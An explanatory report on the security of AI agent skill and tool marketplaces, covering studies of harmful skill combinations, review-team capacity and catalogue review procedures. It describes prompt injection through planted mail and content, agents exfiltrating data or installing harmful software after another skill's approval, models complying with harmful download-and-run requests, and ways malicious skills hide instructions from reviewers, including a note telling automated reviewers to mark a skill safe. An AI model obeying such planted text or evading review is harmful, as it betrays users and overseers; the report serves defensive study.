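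A scanner from the network equipment company Cisco had flagged at least one skill as unsafe in 522 of the 612 chains. It rated every skill as safe in only 84 (13.7%), and its ratings were missing or incomplete for the other six. A reviewer who used that scanner as well as ClawHub's label would have had a reason to look more closely at some part of most chains, but couldn't have learned from a warning about one skill which other skill makes it dangerous.

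### Two skills compared with one

Neither study shows directly how much a second skill changes what an agent does. Xie and colleagues designed SCR-Bench to measure this. They wrote the cases themselves and ran them with simulated files, services and approvals. They counted a run as harmful only if it had a harmful result in the simulated system, not if the model only described a harmful step. The cases cover three mechanisms.

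In capability flow, one skill finds a target, such as a file or device, and a second skill acts on it in a way neither could alone. In trust transfer, described earlier, a harmful installation follows a reviewing skill's approval. In authorization confusion, the agent treats advice or findings from one skill as permission for a risky decision.

| Mechanism | Models tested | Harmful rate in the baseline | Harmful rate in combination | Range between models in combination |
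|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability flow | 9 | 0% with only the first skill, 1.4% with only the second | 33.6% | 0% to 91.5% |
| Trust transfer | 5 | 1.1% | 83.9% | 25.2% to 100% |
| Authorization confusion | 10 | 15.7% | 34.0% | 7.3% to 88.4% |

The near-zero baselines for capability flow are less informative than they look. A run counted as harmful only if the agent found a target and then acted on it, which an agent with a single skill could hardly do, whatever the model. The 33.6% rate is more useful because the prompts in those runs described ordinary tasks and didn't tell the agent to chain the skills. Explicit instructions to use both skills raised the rate only to 35.9%.

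Results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.5 completed none of the capability-flow chains, while DeepSeek-V4 completed 91.5%. GPT-5.4 completed 4.4%, but its successor GPT-5.5 completed 48.1% with the same skills and tasks. A company that approved a set of tools after testing them with GPT-5.4 would have had to test them again after upgrading to GPT-5.5, even though the tools hadn't changed.

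A model could also score low on one mechanism and high on another. Opus 4.5, which had the best result for capability flow, installed the harmful software in all 401 trust-transfer trials after a reviewing skill had approved it, but installed nothing harmful without that approval.

The evidence that combinations cause authorization confusion is weaker, because much of the effect seems to come from relevant-sounding text of any origin. Related information about the task, with no second skill involved, raised risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%, which is 11 of the 18 percentage points in the table. In a subset of 52 cases that met a stricter standard, plain findings from an advisory skill led to risky approvals 18.4% of the time, compared with 35.1% for related information alone.

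Xie and colleagues built all the cases behind these rates to be risky. The rates estimate *r*, the risk of a path, for hand-picked paths, and don't measure how many such paths a real catalogue contains.

### Harmful requests with no skills installed

SkillReact provides the strongest evidence against blaming combinations. Besides counting pairs, Wang and colleagues gave models the text of real skills, using 13 pairs whose capabilities allow downloading a script and running it, and asked the models directly to do both. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued at least the download command in all 39 trials and the full sequence in 36. In a stricter rerun with three of the pairs, Haiku issued the full sequence in all nine trials. Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight and refused once, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

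The researchers then kept the request the same and changed only the skills. They used six models from other companies and ran each three times per condition.

| Skills given to the model | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| The first skill of the pair | 12 of 18 |
| The second skill of the pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The matching pair | 11 of 18 |

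Models complied most often when they had no skills at all, and the matching pair of skills had no more effect than an unrelated pair. The choice of model mattered much more. When asked nine times with the matching pairs, three of the six models complied fully every time, while Qwen3.7-max did so only once. When a user openly asks for something harmful, the model's willingness to refuse seems to matter more than which skills are installed.

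This is good evidence that a dangerous pair doesn't make a model more willing, but poor evidence about whether it makes the model more able. The six models in the control only wrote answers and had no tools to run. In the trials with Claude models, the agent had a general command line, which can download and run a script whatever skills are present. Neither setup lets a skill supply an ability that the agent would otherwise lack. Li and colleagues report one test that does. Their agent read a mailbox containing a planted message and sent confidential contract figures to a stranger. When they uninstalled the skill that sends mail and repeated the test with the same message and user request, the agent refused to send anything. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that skills matter most when they provide the missing sink.

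The control also left out the Claude models, so nobody knows whether Haiku would have complied as readily without the skills. A model's willingness to comply can also change with the test setup. In an earlier round of 81 trials, Wang and colleagues described the capabilities in the abstract instead of supplying real skills. Sonnet 4.6 issued forbidden commands in 10 of its 27 trials and Haiku in 4. With real skills, Sonnet issued none in 80 trials over a wider range of requests.

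The two studies seem to contradict each other on planted text. Wang and colleagues planted an instruction in 27 trials, and none led to a forbidden command. Neither did 17 further trials in which the instruction was in a file. Li and colleagues report an attack success rate of 75.1% for Sonnet 4.6, which both groups tested, so the model alone can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues installed working skills, planted text in content that the agent had to read for the user's task, chose chains that had already passed several filters, and allowed two tries. They also observed that models tend to refuse when an attack is directly visible but are worse at stopping one that passes through a chain of skills. Wang and colleagues' result is also imprecise, because zero successes in 27 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

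The three studies test different threats. In SkillReact's main trials, the user asks for something harmful. In KnotScryer's tests, the user is innocent and a stranger has planted the harmful instruction. In SCR-Bench's capability-flow cases, an ordinary-looking task can lead an agent to combine two skills in a harmful way, even without a harmful request or a planted instruction. A defence against one of these threats may not stop the others. Training a model to refuse harmful requests, for example, helps little if the request looks harmless.

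### Why the rates differ by orders of magnitude

| What the researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a forbidden mix of capabilities (Wang and colleagues) | 211,575 pairs | 22.25% |
| The same pairs, corrected by the audit (Wang and colleagues) | 211,575 pairs | about 4%, at most 6.8% on the central estimate |
| Chains that passed every filter (Li and colleagues) | 92.4 million pairs | about 0.0007% |
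| Chains that agents carried out (Li and colleagues) | 612 chains, nine pairings of program and model | 79.2% |
| Runs with harmful capability flow (Xie and colleagues) | 150 constructed cases, nine models | 33.6% |

The first three rates are shares of all the pairs in a collection of skills. The last two are shares of cases that researchers had selected or built because they looked dangerous, so applying 79.2% to a whole catalogue would overstate how common dangerous combinations are.

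Among the first three, the gap between 4% and 0.0007% is a factor of about 6,000. The 0.0007% is rough, because it divides the 612 chains by the number of pairs, and a chain can have more than two skills. Most of the gap comes from how much proof each group required. Wang and colleagues called a pair dangerous if both capabilities were real and a person could imagine the harm. KnotScryer counted a chain only if it had a complete route with evidence for each step, no authorisation on the way and a plausible task connecting the steps. It also limits how many connections it keeps for each output and how many chains it collects for each kind of harm, so its count can grow more slowly than the true number as a catalogue grows. In the random sample of loosely matched candidates, even the most resistant program carried out 1.6%, which suggests that the true share is closer to the audited figure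 than to KnotScryer's.

The two studies also chose skills differently, but this may have narrowed the gap between their results. Wang and colleagues removed every skill that matched a pattern by itself, which took out the skills with the most capabilities. KnotScryer kept any skill with a clean label, including some that both read private data and send it out.

KnotScryer's two counts also give a first hint of how the number of dangerous chains grows in a real catalogue. The full collection has 12.8 times as many skills as the popular subset and 164 times as many pairs, and KnotScryer found 47 times as many chains in it. Chains therefore grew faster than skills but more slowly than pairs. Two counts are far too few to establish a trend, and popular skills may differ from the rest. But on these figures, a review team whose output grew only in proportion to the number of skills would not keep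 up with the number of dangerous chains.

An agent's operator can use the 4% as a rough guide to how many pairs deserve a closer look. KnotScryer's results are a warning that agents will carry out most of the well-supported chains if a stranger's text reaches them. None of these figures gives the chance of harm on an ordinary working day, because none of the three groups measured how often planted text appears.

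### Tools that get in each other's way

Combinations can also fail with no attacker and no harmful request. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* introduced the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that are reasonable on their own make an agent less effective together. The agent may take more steps, cost more, recover badly from errors or fail at the task. In Microsoft's example, an agent can reach GitHub through a browser, a command line or an MCP server, and each works correctly. But switching branches in the browser doesn't switch them on the command line, so the agent can lose track of which version of the code it is working on.

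The researchers examined 1,470 MCP servers for features that make such trouble likely. They found 775 tools that share a name with a tool on another server. The name "search" appears on 32 servers, "send_message" on nine and "execute_command" on eight. Some agent programs stop with an error when two tools share a name, and others add the server's name to tell them apart. An oversized result can also leave an agent no room to use its other tools. Half of the tools the researchers could run returned 98 tokens (the word fragments that models read) or fewer, but 16 returned more than 128,000, enough to fill the whole context of some models.

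Servers also often fail to flag errors. A language model judged that 3,536 of 5,983 results without an error flag described an error. An agent that mistakes such a message for a normal result may pass it to the next tool.

These are counts of risk factors, and the researchers didn't measure how often particular combinations failed. Microsoft's *How to diagnose conflicts between AI agent extensions* (2026) comes closer. Waldek Mastykarz reports there that an extension that consistently improved an agent's work on its own could make it worse when one other extension was present, though the article gives no rates. Two tools may have such similar descriptions that the agent picks the wrong one. They may give contradictory advice, for example about which version of a software kit to use. Or they may compete for the same job, so that the agent calls both or assumes one has done the other's work.

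The best measurements suggest that the number of tools is less of a problem than it appears. In *ToolBottleneckBench*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave 21 combinations of model and settings the same office tasks while changing the number of tools in view. Going from 8 tools to 128 lowered the success rate by 17.5 percentage points, or by 12.3 points if the list shrank to the relevant tools after the agent's first correct call. In the second arrangement, most of the loss coincided with a limit of 1,024 tokens on each response, which cut some models off before they had finished choosing a tool. Eight of the 21 combinations never reached the limit, and their success rates changed by no more than 2.8 points. For the six that reached it most often, raising the limit sixteenfold shrank the loss from 43.7 points to 2.7. The extra tools were similar to the right ones, but the request stated which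 route to use, so tools with truly ambiguous descriptions might have lowered success rates more.

Even one tool can interfere with a model's use of what it already knows. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) reports that models sometimes failed questions they could otherwise answer when an unnecessary tool from the same field was available, even if they never called it. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope recovered most of the lost answers, but the models then used the tool somewhat less when they needed it.

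Capability labels don't reveal this sort of conflict, because two search tools with confusing names may each have the right capabilities. A catalogue can automatically check each new tool's name against an index to find duplicates, but similar meanings and contradictory advice are harder to find without running the tools together. In *Tool-space Interference*, Easterbrook and Payne recommend that marketplaces test submitted servers, publish the results and consider rejecting servers with too many tools. Those tests would catch oversized results and unhelpful error messages, but each test covers only one server.

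## Estimating how much a review team can handle

A program can compare thousands of pairs of tools in seconds, but people still settle the doubtful cases, and at Apple and WordPress a person looks at every new submission. The number of reviews these people can finish in a week limits how fast a catalogue can grow without a backlog of submissions.

### How a backlog forms

A team's weekly capacity *c* is the number of reviewers multiplied by the number of submissions each one finishes in a week. If *s* submissions arrive each week and *s* is larger than *c*, the backlog after *t* weeks is

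*B* = *B*₀ + (*s* − *c*) × *t*

where *B*₀ is the number already waiting. A team that works in order of arrival needs *B* ÷ *c* weeks to reach a new submission.

Suppose ten reviewers each finish 40 submissions a week, giving the team a capacity of 400, and 500 submissions arrive each week. The backlog grows by 100 a week and reaches 1,000 after ten weeks. Someone who submits a tool then will wait 1,000 ÷ 400 = 2.5 weeks.

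Clearing a backlog takes more reviewers than keeping it from growing. Three extra reviewers would raise capacity to 520, but clearing the backlog would take them 50 weeks. Five extra would clear it in ten. New reviewers also need training, which takes about two months at WordPress, according to the WordPress Plugins Team's *Update on the status of the team* (2026). In that time, the queue in this example would grow by another 800 or 900.

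Chance matters much less at these volumes. In the simplest queueing model, if a team can finish 400 submissions a week and receives 380 at random times, each submission takes an average of 1 ÷ (400 − 380) of a week, or about eight hours, including waiting. A queue of several weeks suggests a lasting shortage of capacity or that reviewers have left.

Many submissions also need more than one review. The WordPress Plugins Team reviews plugins that extend WordPress, a program for building websites. The team's *A Year in the Plugins Team* (2026) reports 12,713 plugins and more than 58,000 reviews in 2025, or about 4.6 reviews per plugin. A manager who plans for one review per submission will hire far too few reviewers.

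### Apple's reviewers and Google's blocked apps

In 2009 Apple told American regulators that it had 40 full-time reviewers for 8,500 new apps and updates a week, and that at least two of them studied each app. *40 staffers. 2 reviews. 8,500 iPhone apps per week* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2009) cites an estimate that this left each reviewer about six minutes per app. Newer figures emerged in 2021, at the trial of a lawsuit by the games company Epic over Apple's control of the App Store. *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (MacRumors, 2021) reports 500 reviewers for 100,000 submissions a week, which is 40 submissions per reviewer each working day, or 12 minutes apiece.

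Between those two dates, the number of submissions grew by a factor of 11.8 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 12.5. Reviewers grew almost in proportion to submissions, even though by 2021 Apple's software tested every app before a person saw it. Two people no longer always looked at each app, so some of the time saved may have gone into longer reviews.

The workload was probably heavier in between. CNBC reported that Apple had 300 reviewers, each with a quota of 50 to 100 apps a day (9to5Mac, 2019). Apple was receiving about five million submissions a year at the time, or about 64 per reviewer per working day, which is consistent with those quotas. Review times also vary widely. Apple's review director testified that some updates take hours and others up to a minute, according to AppleInsider's *First look at App Store human review station*.

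Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 23% of them, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. That is 17% more submissions than the 7.8 million reported in 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*. Apple doesn't publish the number of reviewers alongside these totals, so the last two rows below assume it still has 500.

| Year | Submissions a week | Reviewers | Submissions per reviewer per working day |
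|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 8,500 | 40 | 43, each seen by at least two people |
| 2019 | about 96,000 | 300 | 64 |
| 2021 | 100,000 | 500 | 40 |
| 2025 | 175,000 | 500 (assumed) | 70 |
| Early 2026 | over 200,000 | 500 (assumed) | over 80 |

A reviewer who handles 80 submissions a day has six minutes for each, as in 2009. To keep spending 12 minutes on each, as in 2021, Apple would need about 1,000 reviewers.

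Google's figures are much less useful for this purpose. Google reports that in 2025 it banned more than 80,000 developer accounts and kept over 1.75 million rule-breaking apps off Google Play, its Android app store, down from 2.36 million in 2024. It attributes the 2025 figures to deterrence, saying that identity checks on developers and compulsory checks before review discourage people from trying. That may be right, but the 26% fall in blocked apps could also mean that Google missed more bad ones. The number of blocked apps isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct, or to estimate the workload without knowing the number of submissions and reviewers.

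### How WordPress cleared its backlog

The WordPress plugin review team lost its most productive reviewer in 2023. Mika Epstein had reviewed 5,297 new plugins in the previous year, about 100 a week, according to the WordPress Plugins Team's *Turning the Tide*. Six new volunteers took over, with a little over 50 hours a week between them. Each review took them two hours at first, so they could finish about 25 a week at most. In one week that July, 92 plugins arrived and the team approved 10. The WordPress Plugins Team's *Plugin Review Team* (2023) put the queue at 1,299, including 517 plugins that reviewers had already replied to.

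WP Tavern's *WordPress Plugin Review Team Onboards New Members* reports that by September the queue notice showed 1,260 plugins and a wait of at least 91 days. If that wait was based on a steady pace, the team was reviewing about 97 plugins a week. New plugins were arriving at roughly the same rate, so the backlog had stopped growing quickly but wasn't shrinking.

The team then changed several things at once:

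- It recruited three more people.
- The volunteers got faster with practice, and an initial review now took 10 to 20 minutes.
- Reviewers stopped an initial review at the first one or two serious problems and wrote to the author. About half of all authors never replied, so a full review would often have been wasted.
- Over 95% of plugins had the same three or four errors. The team asked authors to fix these themselves and released a program, Plugin Check, to find them.

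At 15 minutes each, 50 hours a week would cover 200 initial reviews instead of 25, but the volunteers also had to answer authors and handle security reports. WordPress contributor dd32 (2024) reported in *Provide a view of the pending review queue, and allow for removal* that the queue was down to 284 plugins and 19 days by February 2024. It briefly reached zero that October (WordPress Plugins Team, 2024).

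Most of this gain came from practice, shorter reviews and moving work to authors, before AI played much part. Gains of this kind are limited, because a reviewer can go from two hours to 15 minutes only once and an author can do only so much of the checking.

### Mozilla listed first and reviewed later

Until September 2017, Mozilla reviewed Firefox add-ons before listing them, and developers could wait for weeks. Mozilla was then replacing its old add-on format, which gave add-ons almost unlimited access to the browser, with WebExtensions, which allows only set functions and declared permissions. Because add-ons in the new format could do less damage, Mozilla began listing them once they passed automatic checks. Human reviewers checked them afterwards, starting with those that looked riskiest.

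This removed the wait for authors, but reviewers still had to do the work. In the earlier example, the 1,000 unreviewed tools would now be in the catalogue, where users could install them. A longer backlog means a bad tool stays available for longer before anyone reviews it.

In August 2018 Mozilla removed 23 add-ons that had been sending users' browsing data to outside servers. One of them, Web Security, had over 200,000 users, and Mozilla had recently recommended it. The new system may not be to blame, since reporters had caught another popular add-on, Web of Trust, selling browsing histories in 2016, when human review still came first. But in 2019 Mozilla brought back fuller human review for a small group of add-ons, its Recommended Extensions.

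### What AI did to the queues

WordPress received 100 to 150 new plugins a week from 2022 to 2024, about 330 a week by the end of 2025, and about 700 a week in May 2026. The WordPress Plugins Team attributes much of the rise to AI, which lets people with little programming experience write plugins. Its early evidence was indirect, because *The WordPress Ecosystem is Growing* (2025) counted plugins with "AI" in their titles, which shows that a plugin uses AI, not that AI wrote it. Still, the timing fits the team's explanation, and Apple saw a similar rise. TweakTown (2026) reports about 560,000 new apps in the App Store in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025, and attributes most of the increase to people building apps with AI.

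In 2025 the WordPress team reviewed 40.6% more plugins than in 2024 without growing, and kept the queue stable. It credits better tools for reviewers, including AI that checks whether a plugin's name is too close to an existing one. Submissions had also improved. Plugin Check had been running automatically on new submissions since September 2024, and the team says this cut the problems it found by 41%.

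Plugins then began arriving faster than the team could review them, and the queue rose from 301 at the start of February 2026 to 580 at the end of the month and about 1,050 in mid-April. About 500 new plugins arrived each week in March and April, so the queue's growth over that period implies that the team could review about 430 a week. At that rate, the wait at the peak would have been nearly two and a half weeks, very close to the worked example.

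Three new reviewers started in April, and in May the team completed nearly 3,000 initial reviews, or about 680 a week, compared with around 1,100 in the same month a year earlier. It is unclear how much of the increase came from AI. Divided among the three new reviewers, the extra 250 reviews a week since spring come to about 83 each, a little below Epstein's old pace. The new reviewers could therefore account for all of the extra reviews, although beginners seldom work that fast, and the team says that AI-assisted checks helped. Even this record pace only about matched the 700 arrivals a week, and the queue had begun to grow again by June.

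The team's claim that the queue fell to nearly zero also covers only plugins that nobody had looked at yet. On 20 April, the WordPress Plugins Team (2026) listed 827 of these among 4,891 open submissions. Two weeks later, it listed 478 among 4,770 (WordPress Plugins Team, 2026). The number of open submissions that had already received a first reply therefore rose from 4,064 to 4,292. Many of their authors will never write back, as happened with 38.7% of the plugins reviewed in 2025, but each author who does will give the reviewers more work.

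The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back* argues that the surge of AI-written apps has outpaced Apple's capacity to review them. Apple disputes this. According to 9to5Mac, the company said it had processed more than 200,000 submissions a week for 12 weeks, in 1.5 days on average and 90% of them within 48 hours. At that rate, about 43,000 submissions are in review or waiting at any moment, which is normal as long as the number stays level.

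*First iOS release stuck in "Waiting for Review" since July 21, 2026* (2026), a thread on Apple's own forum, includes developers' reports of waits of ten days or more. These reports and Apple's statement can both be true. If 10% of 200,000 weekly submissions take longer than 48 hours, that is 20,000 slow reviews a week. Apple's statement also dates from the spring, and waits may have lengthened by July.

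### When capacity grows with the computing budget

Whether AI removes a catalogue's need to hire more reviewers depends on how many submissions people must still review. If AI approves or rejects 90% of submissions alone and passes the rest to people, a team that can review 400 submissions a week can handle 4,000. In general, a team that can review *c* submissions can support *c* ÷ *f*, where *f* is the share that needs a person. As long as *f* stays the same, the number of submissions a team can support still grows in proportion to its staff, but each reviewer supports more of them.

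At Apple, *f* is 1 because a person has to review every submission. AI increasingly helps and can shorten each review, but if three of the 12 minutes must be a person's own work, even a perfect assistant can't raise output more than fourfold.

WordPress has brought *f* close to zero for one part of the job, reviewing plugin updates. Until recently, its reviewers read only new plugins, and updates went straight to users. *Protect The Shire* (2026) mentions over 3,000 changes to the plugin repository in a single day. Not every change is a release, but reviewing that many changes at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, a day's work for more than 60 people. The WordPress Plugins Team's *Automated security review for plugin releases* describes a system in which several AI models and a security scanner examine every release. The system blocks any release with a high risk score without waiting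 for anyone on the team. Doubling the computing budget for these checks therefore roughly doubles their capacity.

People still handle the appeals. The team advises authors that publishing a corrected version is almost always faster than waiting for a person to review a disputed result. If automated review wrongly blocked 1% of 3,000 releases a day, authors could file 30 appeals a day, so *f* is small but still sets a limit.

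Machine-checked proofs can further reduce the work people have to do. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. A separate program checks each step, so nobody needs to reread the proof. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, had taken 20 person-years. The small number of specialists used to limit how much software could be verified, but that amount can now grow with computing power.

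Someone must still decide which property to prove, and each proof covers only that property. One of the new proofs shows that test programs built from a certain library can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. A similar proof for the mail sender described earlier might show that it always sends the given text to the given address. That would be useful to know, but the agent could still use the tool to send a stranger the user's password-reset messages.

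### What doubled capacity buys

For all these teams, human or machine, the number of checks grows roughly linearly with the number of reviewers or the budget. How useful those checks are depends on what must be checked.

A review team that can do 4,950 checks can cover 4,950 tools if each tool needs one check, but only 100 if each pair of tools needs one, since 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950. Doubling the team's capacity to 9,900 checks doubles the number of tools it can cover with per-tool review, but raises the number it can cover with pairwise review only to 141. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, so doubling the checks increases pairwise coverage by a factor of about √2, or 1.4.

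| Capacity multiplied by | Tools covered, one check per tool | Tools covered, one check per pair | Tools covered, one check per triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times as many | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 100 | 100 times | 10 times | 4.6 times |

Cheaper machine review doesn't solve this problem, because a lower price only multiplies capacity by a fixed factor. ClawHub grew to about 2.5 times its size between March and November 2026. Reviewing every tool in November would have taken about 2.5 times as much capacity as in March, and reviewing every pair about 6.5 times as much.

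The gap between reviewing skills and reviewing pairs is even wider in the daily work. Between late June and mid-July, ClawHub added about 133 skills a day to a catalogue of about 68,000. Each new skill forms a pair with every skill already there, which makes about 9 million new pairs a day. If an AI reviewer charged one cent per check, an invented but modest price, reviewing the new skills would cost $1.33 a day and reviewing the new pairs about $90,000. If ClawHub kept adding 133 skills a day, the daily cost of reviewing pairs would keep rising, while the cost of reviewing skills would stay the same.

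A program such as SkillReact can compare capability labels for far less than a cent a pair, but someone then has to judge the pairs it flags. If SkillReact set aside and flagged the same proportions of pairs as in its earlier run on ClawHub, it would flag about 370,000 new pairs a day. The audit of that earlier run covered 200 flags.

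## Checking each tool before it is listed

Because judging every pair takes so much work, catalogue operators review tools one at a time. In a full review, the operator checks who the publisher is, compares the tool's description with what it does, scans the code, has a language model read the instructions, runs the tool in isolation, and gives a verdict. Most catalogues use only some of these steps.

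The best public example of the later steps in sequence is *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a study by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) for the USENIX Security conference. They collected 98,380 skills from SkillsMP and a smaller index, skills.rest, in January 2026. A scan of code and instructions flagged 4,287 of them, trial runs produced warning signs for 762 of those, and two researchers confirmed 157 as malicious.

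### The publisher and the description

Checking a publisher's identity takes little human effort because a program can do most of it. Before anyone can publish under a name in the official MCP Registry, they must prove that they control the matching GitHub account or web domain. This makes it harder to impersonate a company, as attackers often do. One publisher was behind 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Each of the 85 imitated a different brand, and all of them shared 26 identical lines of text.

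A known author can still publish an unsafe tool. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, describes a skill for controlling Roku television devices. Its author is a known maintainer of OpenClaw, the project that runs ClawHub. The skill could also take commands through the messaging service Telegram, without clear access control, and its description didn't make this plain. ClawHub rated the skill suspicious, although the researchers consider it a genuine tool.

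The second step would catch a mismatch like the one Liu and colleagues found in a calculator, which had no reason to open a network connection but gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine. Of their 157 malicious skills, 115 (73%) did something that nobody could have inferred from the description, most often contacting an undisclosed address. They consider comparing description with behaviour the most productive check. However, they looked for undisclosed behaviour only in malicious skills, so their figures don't show how often this check would raise a false alarm. The Roku skill suggests that honest authors also leave things out of their descriptions.

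### Scanning the code and reading the prose

A static scan searches a tool's files for known danger signs without running them. Typical signs are a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it, or code disguised as a block of random characters. Scanning takes very little time. Liu and colleagues put all 98,380 skills through their whole procedure, including the trial runs, in about 72 hours on one server, or less than three seconds a skill.

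Static scanners do badly when the meaning of what they scan depends on context. The same researchers examined false alarms from Cisco's skill scanner and found that it had flagged a routine Python text-search function as an attack and example passwords in documentation as real leaks. Even if the scanner had caught every malicious skill in the collection, at most 1.1% of its alarms would have been correct.

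Antivirus tools are better at recognising known malware. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 antivirus engines, examines every skill on ClawHub. But many harmful skills contain no harmful code. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted to the service, of which 6,637 were malicious. In 62% of the malicious ones, the attack consisted entirely of instructions in ordinary language. (The high share of malicious skills reflects what people send to VirusTotal, so it is a poor guide to what a catalogue contains.)

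Detecting such instructions requires interpreting what they mean. VirusTotal (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash model to summarise what a skill does, regardless of its description. A model can recognise the danger in a skill like the e-mail skill Liu and colleagues found, which contained instructions for the agent to blind-copy messages to an attacker and never mention it. Reading a skill also takes fairly little compute, since the main file of a typical clean skill on ClawHub has about 4,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens, although scripts and other files add to that.

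Some attackers hide the text. VirusTotal found hidden instructions in 90 of the 6,637 malicious skills:

- 56 skills put them after long runs of blank lines, up to 825 in one case.
- 28 put them in HTML comments, which web pages don't display.
- 6 used invisible characters.

A person reading the skill's web page will miss all of these. A model given the raw file can see them, unless the scanning program cuts long files short. Removing invisible characters and blank lines before the scan solves most of the problem, and hiding is rare anyway.

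Text addressed to a reviewing model can also mislead it. One skill in the collection was presented as a security tool for finding hidden characters but contained 888 of them. It ended with a note telling automated reviewers that the skill had passed an audit and that they should mark it as safe. Removing hidden content from the file doesn't prevent this kind of prompt injection, because the note is in plain view.

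### Trial runs and the verdict

In a trial run, the reviewer starts the tool in an isolated environment, or sandbox, and watches what it does. Liu and colleagues supplied fake passwords and keys and recorded all network traffic. If a fake key left the sandbox, they had direct evidence of theft. They ran each skill three to five times with different inputs, within a limit of 60 seconds.

Koc and colleagues call sandbox testing the most accurate signal but say it is hard to do for a whole registry. Giving each tool a realistic setting is probably a bigger obstacle than machine time. At one minute each, the 67,453 skills in their study would take about 1,120 hours, or half a day on 100 machines. But a tool for managing invoices does nothing useful without an account that contains invoices. Anthropic and OpenAI leave this setup to developers, who must supply a test account with sample data if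 their tool needs a login.

Malware can also stay inactive during a test. Liu and colleagues re-examined 413 of the 4,130 skills that their scan had flagged but they had not confirmed as malicious. They classed 93.2% of these as dormant malware, which might start only after a certain date or on a company's own servers. If that share held for all 4,130, there would be about 3,850 more malicious skills, and the rate in the whole collection would be about 4% instead of 0.16%. That seems too high, because most of the unconfirmed skills that did set off an alarm in the sandbox turned out to be legitimate, and it would be strange if nearly all of those that set off no alarm were malware. The 157 confirmed cases are a minimum, but nobody knows how much higher the true number is.

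People are best at telling an attack from a legitimate tool that looks like one. Of the 762 skills that raised an alarm in the sandbox, the two researchers dismissed 605 as false alarms, mostly password managers, diagnostic tools and programs for security testing. *MalSkills* (2026), a similar study of about 150,000 skills, reports that people confirmed 400 of the 620 skills that a detector had flagged. Human review is also the most expensive step, so it comes last and covers only what the cheaper steps have flagged.

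### What the large catalogues check

| Catalogue | Who or what reviews | What a listing means | Rules about other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "Community" label | An automatic scan | Anthropic has screened the tool but not reviewed it in depth | Descriptions must not conflict with other tools or make the agent call them unasked |
| Anthropic, "Verified" label | Reviewers who test each tool | The tool worked and met the policy when reviewed | The same |
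| OpenAI | Review before listing, with automatic checks of skills and labels | The plugin meets OpenAI's minimum standard | Each tool must work independently of other plugins |
| Official MCP registry | A check that the publisher controls the name | The publisher controls the name | None |
| ClawHub | Three scanners and a model that weighs their results | A verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious | None in the review procedure |

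Anthropic lists MCP servers as "connectors". New ones get the Community label by default, and Anthropic moves some up to a Verified review if they look highly useful to its users. Because it chooses them for usefulness rather than risk, a dangerous connector that few people want may never get the closer review. Anthropic says even the Verified label "isn't a security audit". Users can easily come across connectors with either label, because every listed connector is eligible for automatic suggestions in chat.

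The written rules are stricter than the review. Anthropic bans hidden instructions, tools that transfer money, and descriptions that don't match what a tool does. It also lets plugins, which are packages that can include skills, use any connector in the directory. A plugin can therefore combine connectors that Anthropic approved separately, and the policy has no rule about which combinations are allowed.

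OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* come closest to dealing with combinations. Developers may not use a tool to instruct the model to call another plugin. They also may not hide many operations behind one general-purpose tool, because reviewers couldn't then examine each operation. These rules can stop a developer from writing a dangerous chain of calls into a tool's description. In the mail example, though, the instruction to combine the tools came from a stranger who hadn't agreed to OpenAI's rules.

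The official MCP registry does much less, by design. Its maintainers left code scanning to the package registries that host the servers' code and to other catalogues that copy its listings. According to Socket, a software security company, the maintainers also put off defences against poisoned tool descriptions until after the first version. The MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy* limits removals to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. The maintainers seem to enforce the last category weakly, since many of the servers that Afsar tried never started. A listing there does not show that anyone has checked the server for safety.

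ClawHub has the most elaborate automatic procedure. In February 2026, it automatically approved any skill that VirusTotal's model classified as benign (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenClaw has since added SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for risks such as hidden instructions and excessive permissions. An AI agent now weighs the results from VirusTotal, SkillSpector and ClawHub's own static scan, together with the publisher's history. OpenClaw says the system handles thousands of new versions a day. All the evidence concerns one skill and its publisher, so the procedure never checks whether two skills are dangerous together.

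### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a catalogue has 65,000 skills, about as many as ClawHub had in June 2026, and 1% of them are malicious. Its scanner catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. Of the 650 malicious skills, the scanner catches 585 and misses 65. It also flags about 3,200 of the 64,350 clean skills. Only 15% of its alarms are correct, even though it classifies nearly 95% of all skills correctly.

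The result depends heavily on how common malicious skills are, and estimates differ widely. Liu and colleagues confirmed 0.16% of skills as malicious. ClawHub's own review classified 206 of 67,453 skills as malicious, or 0.3%. The security company ESET found about the same rate, with more than 3,000 malicious skills among roughly 900,000, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns*. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats in skill marketplaces, gives the highest estimate of the four, 1.9%, based on 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills.

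| Share of skills that are malicious | Caught | Missed | Clean skills flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 1,112 | 123 | 3,188 | 26% |
| 1% | 585 | 65 | 3,218 | 15% |
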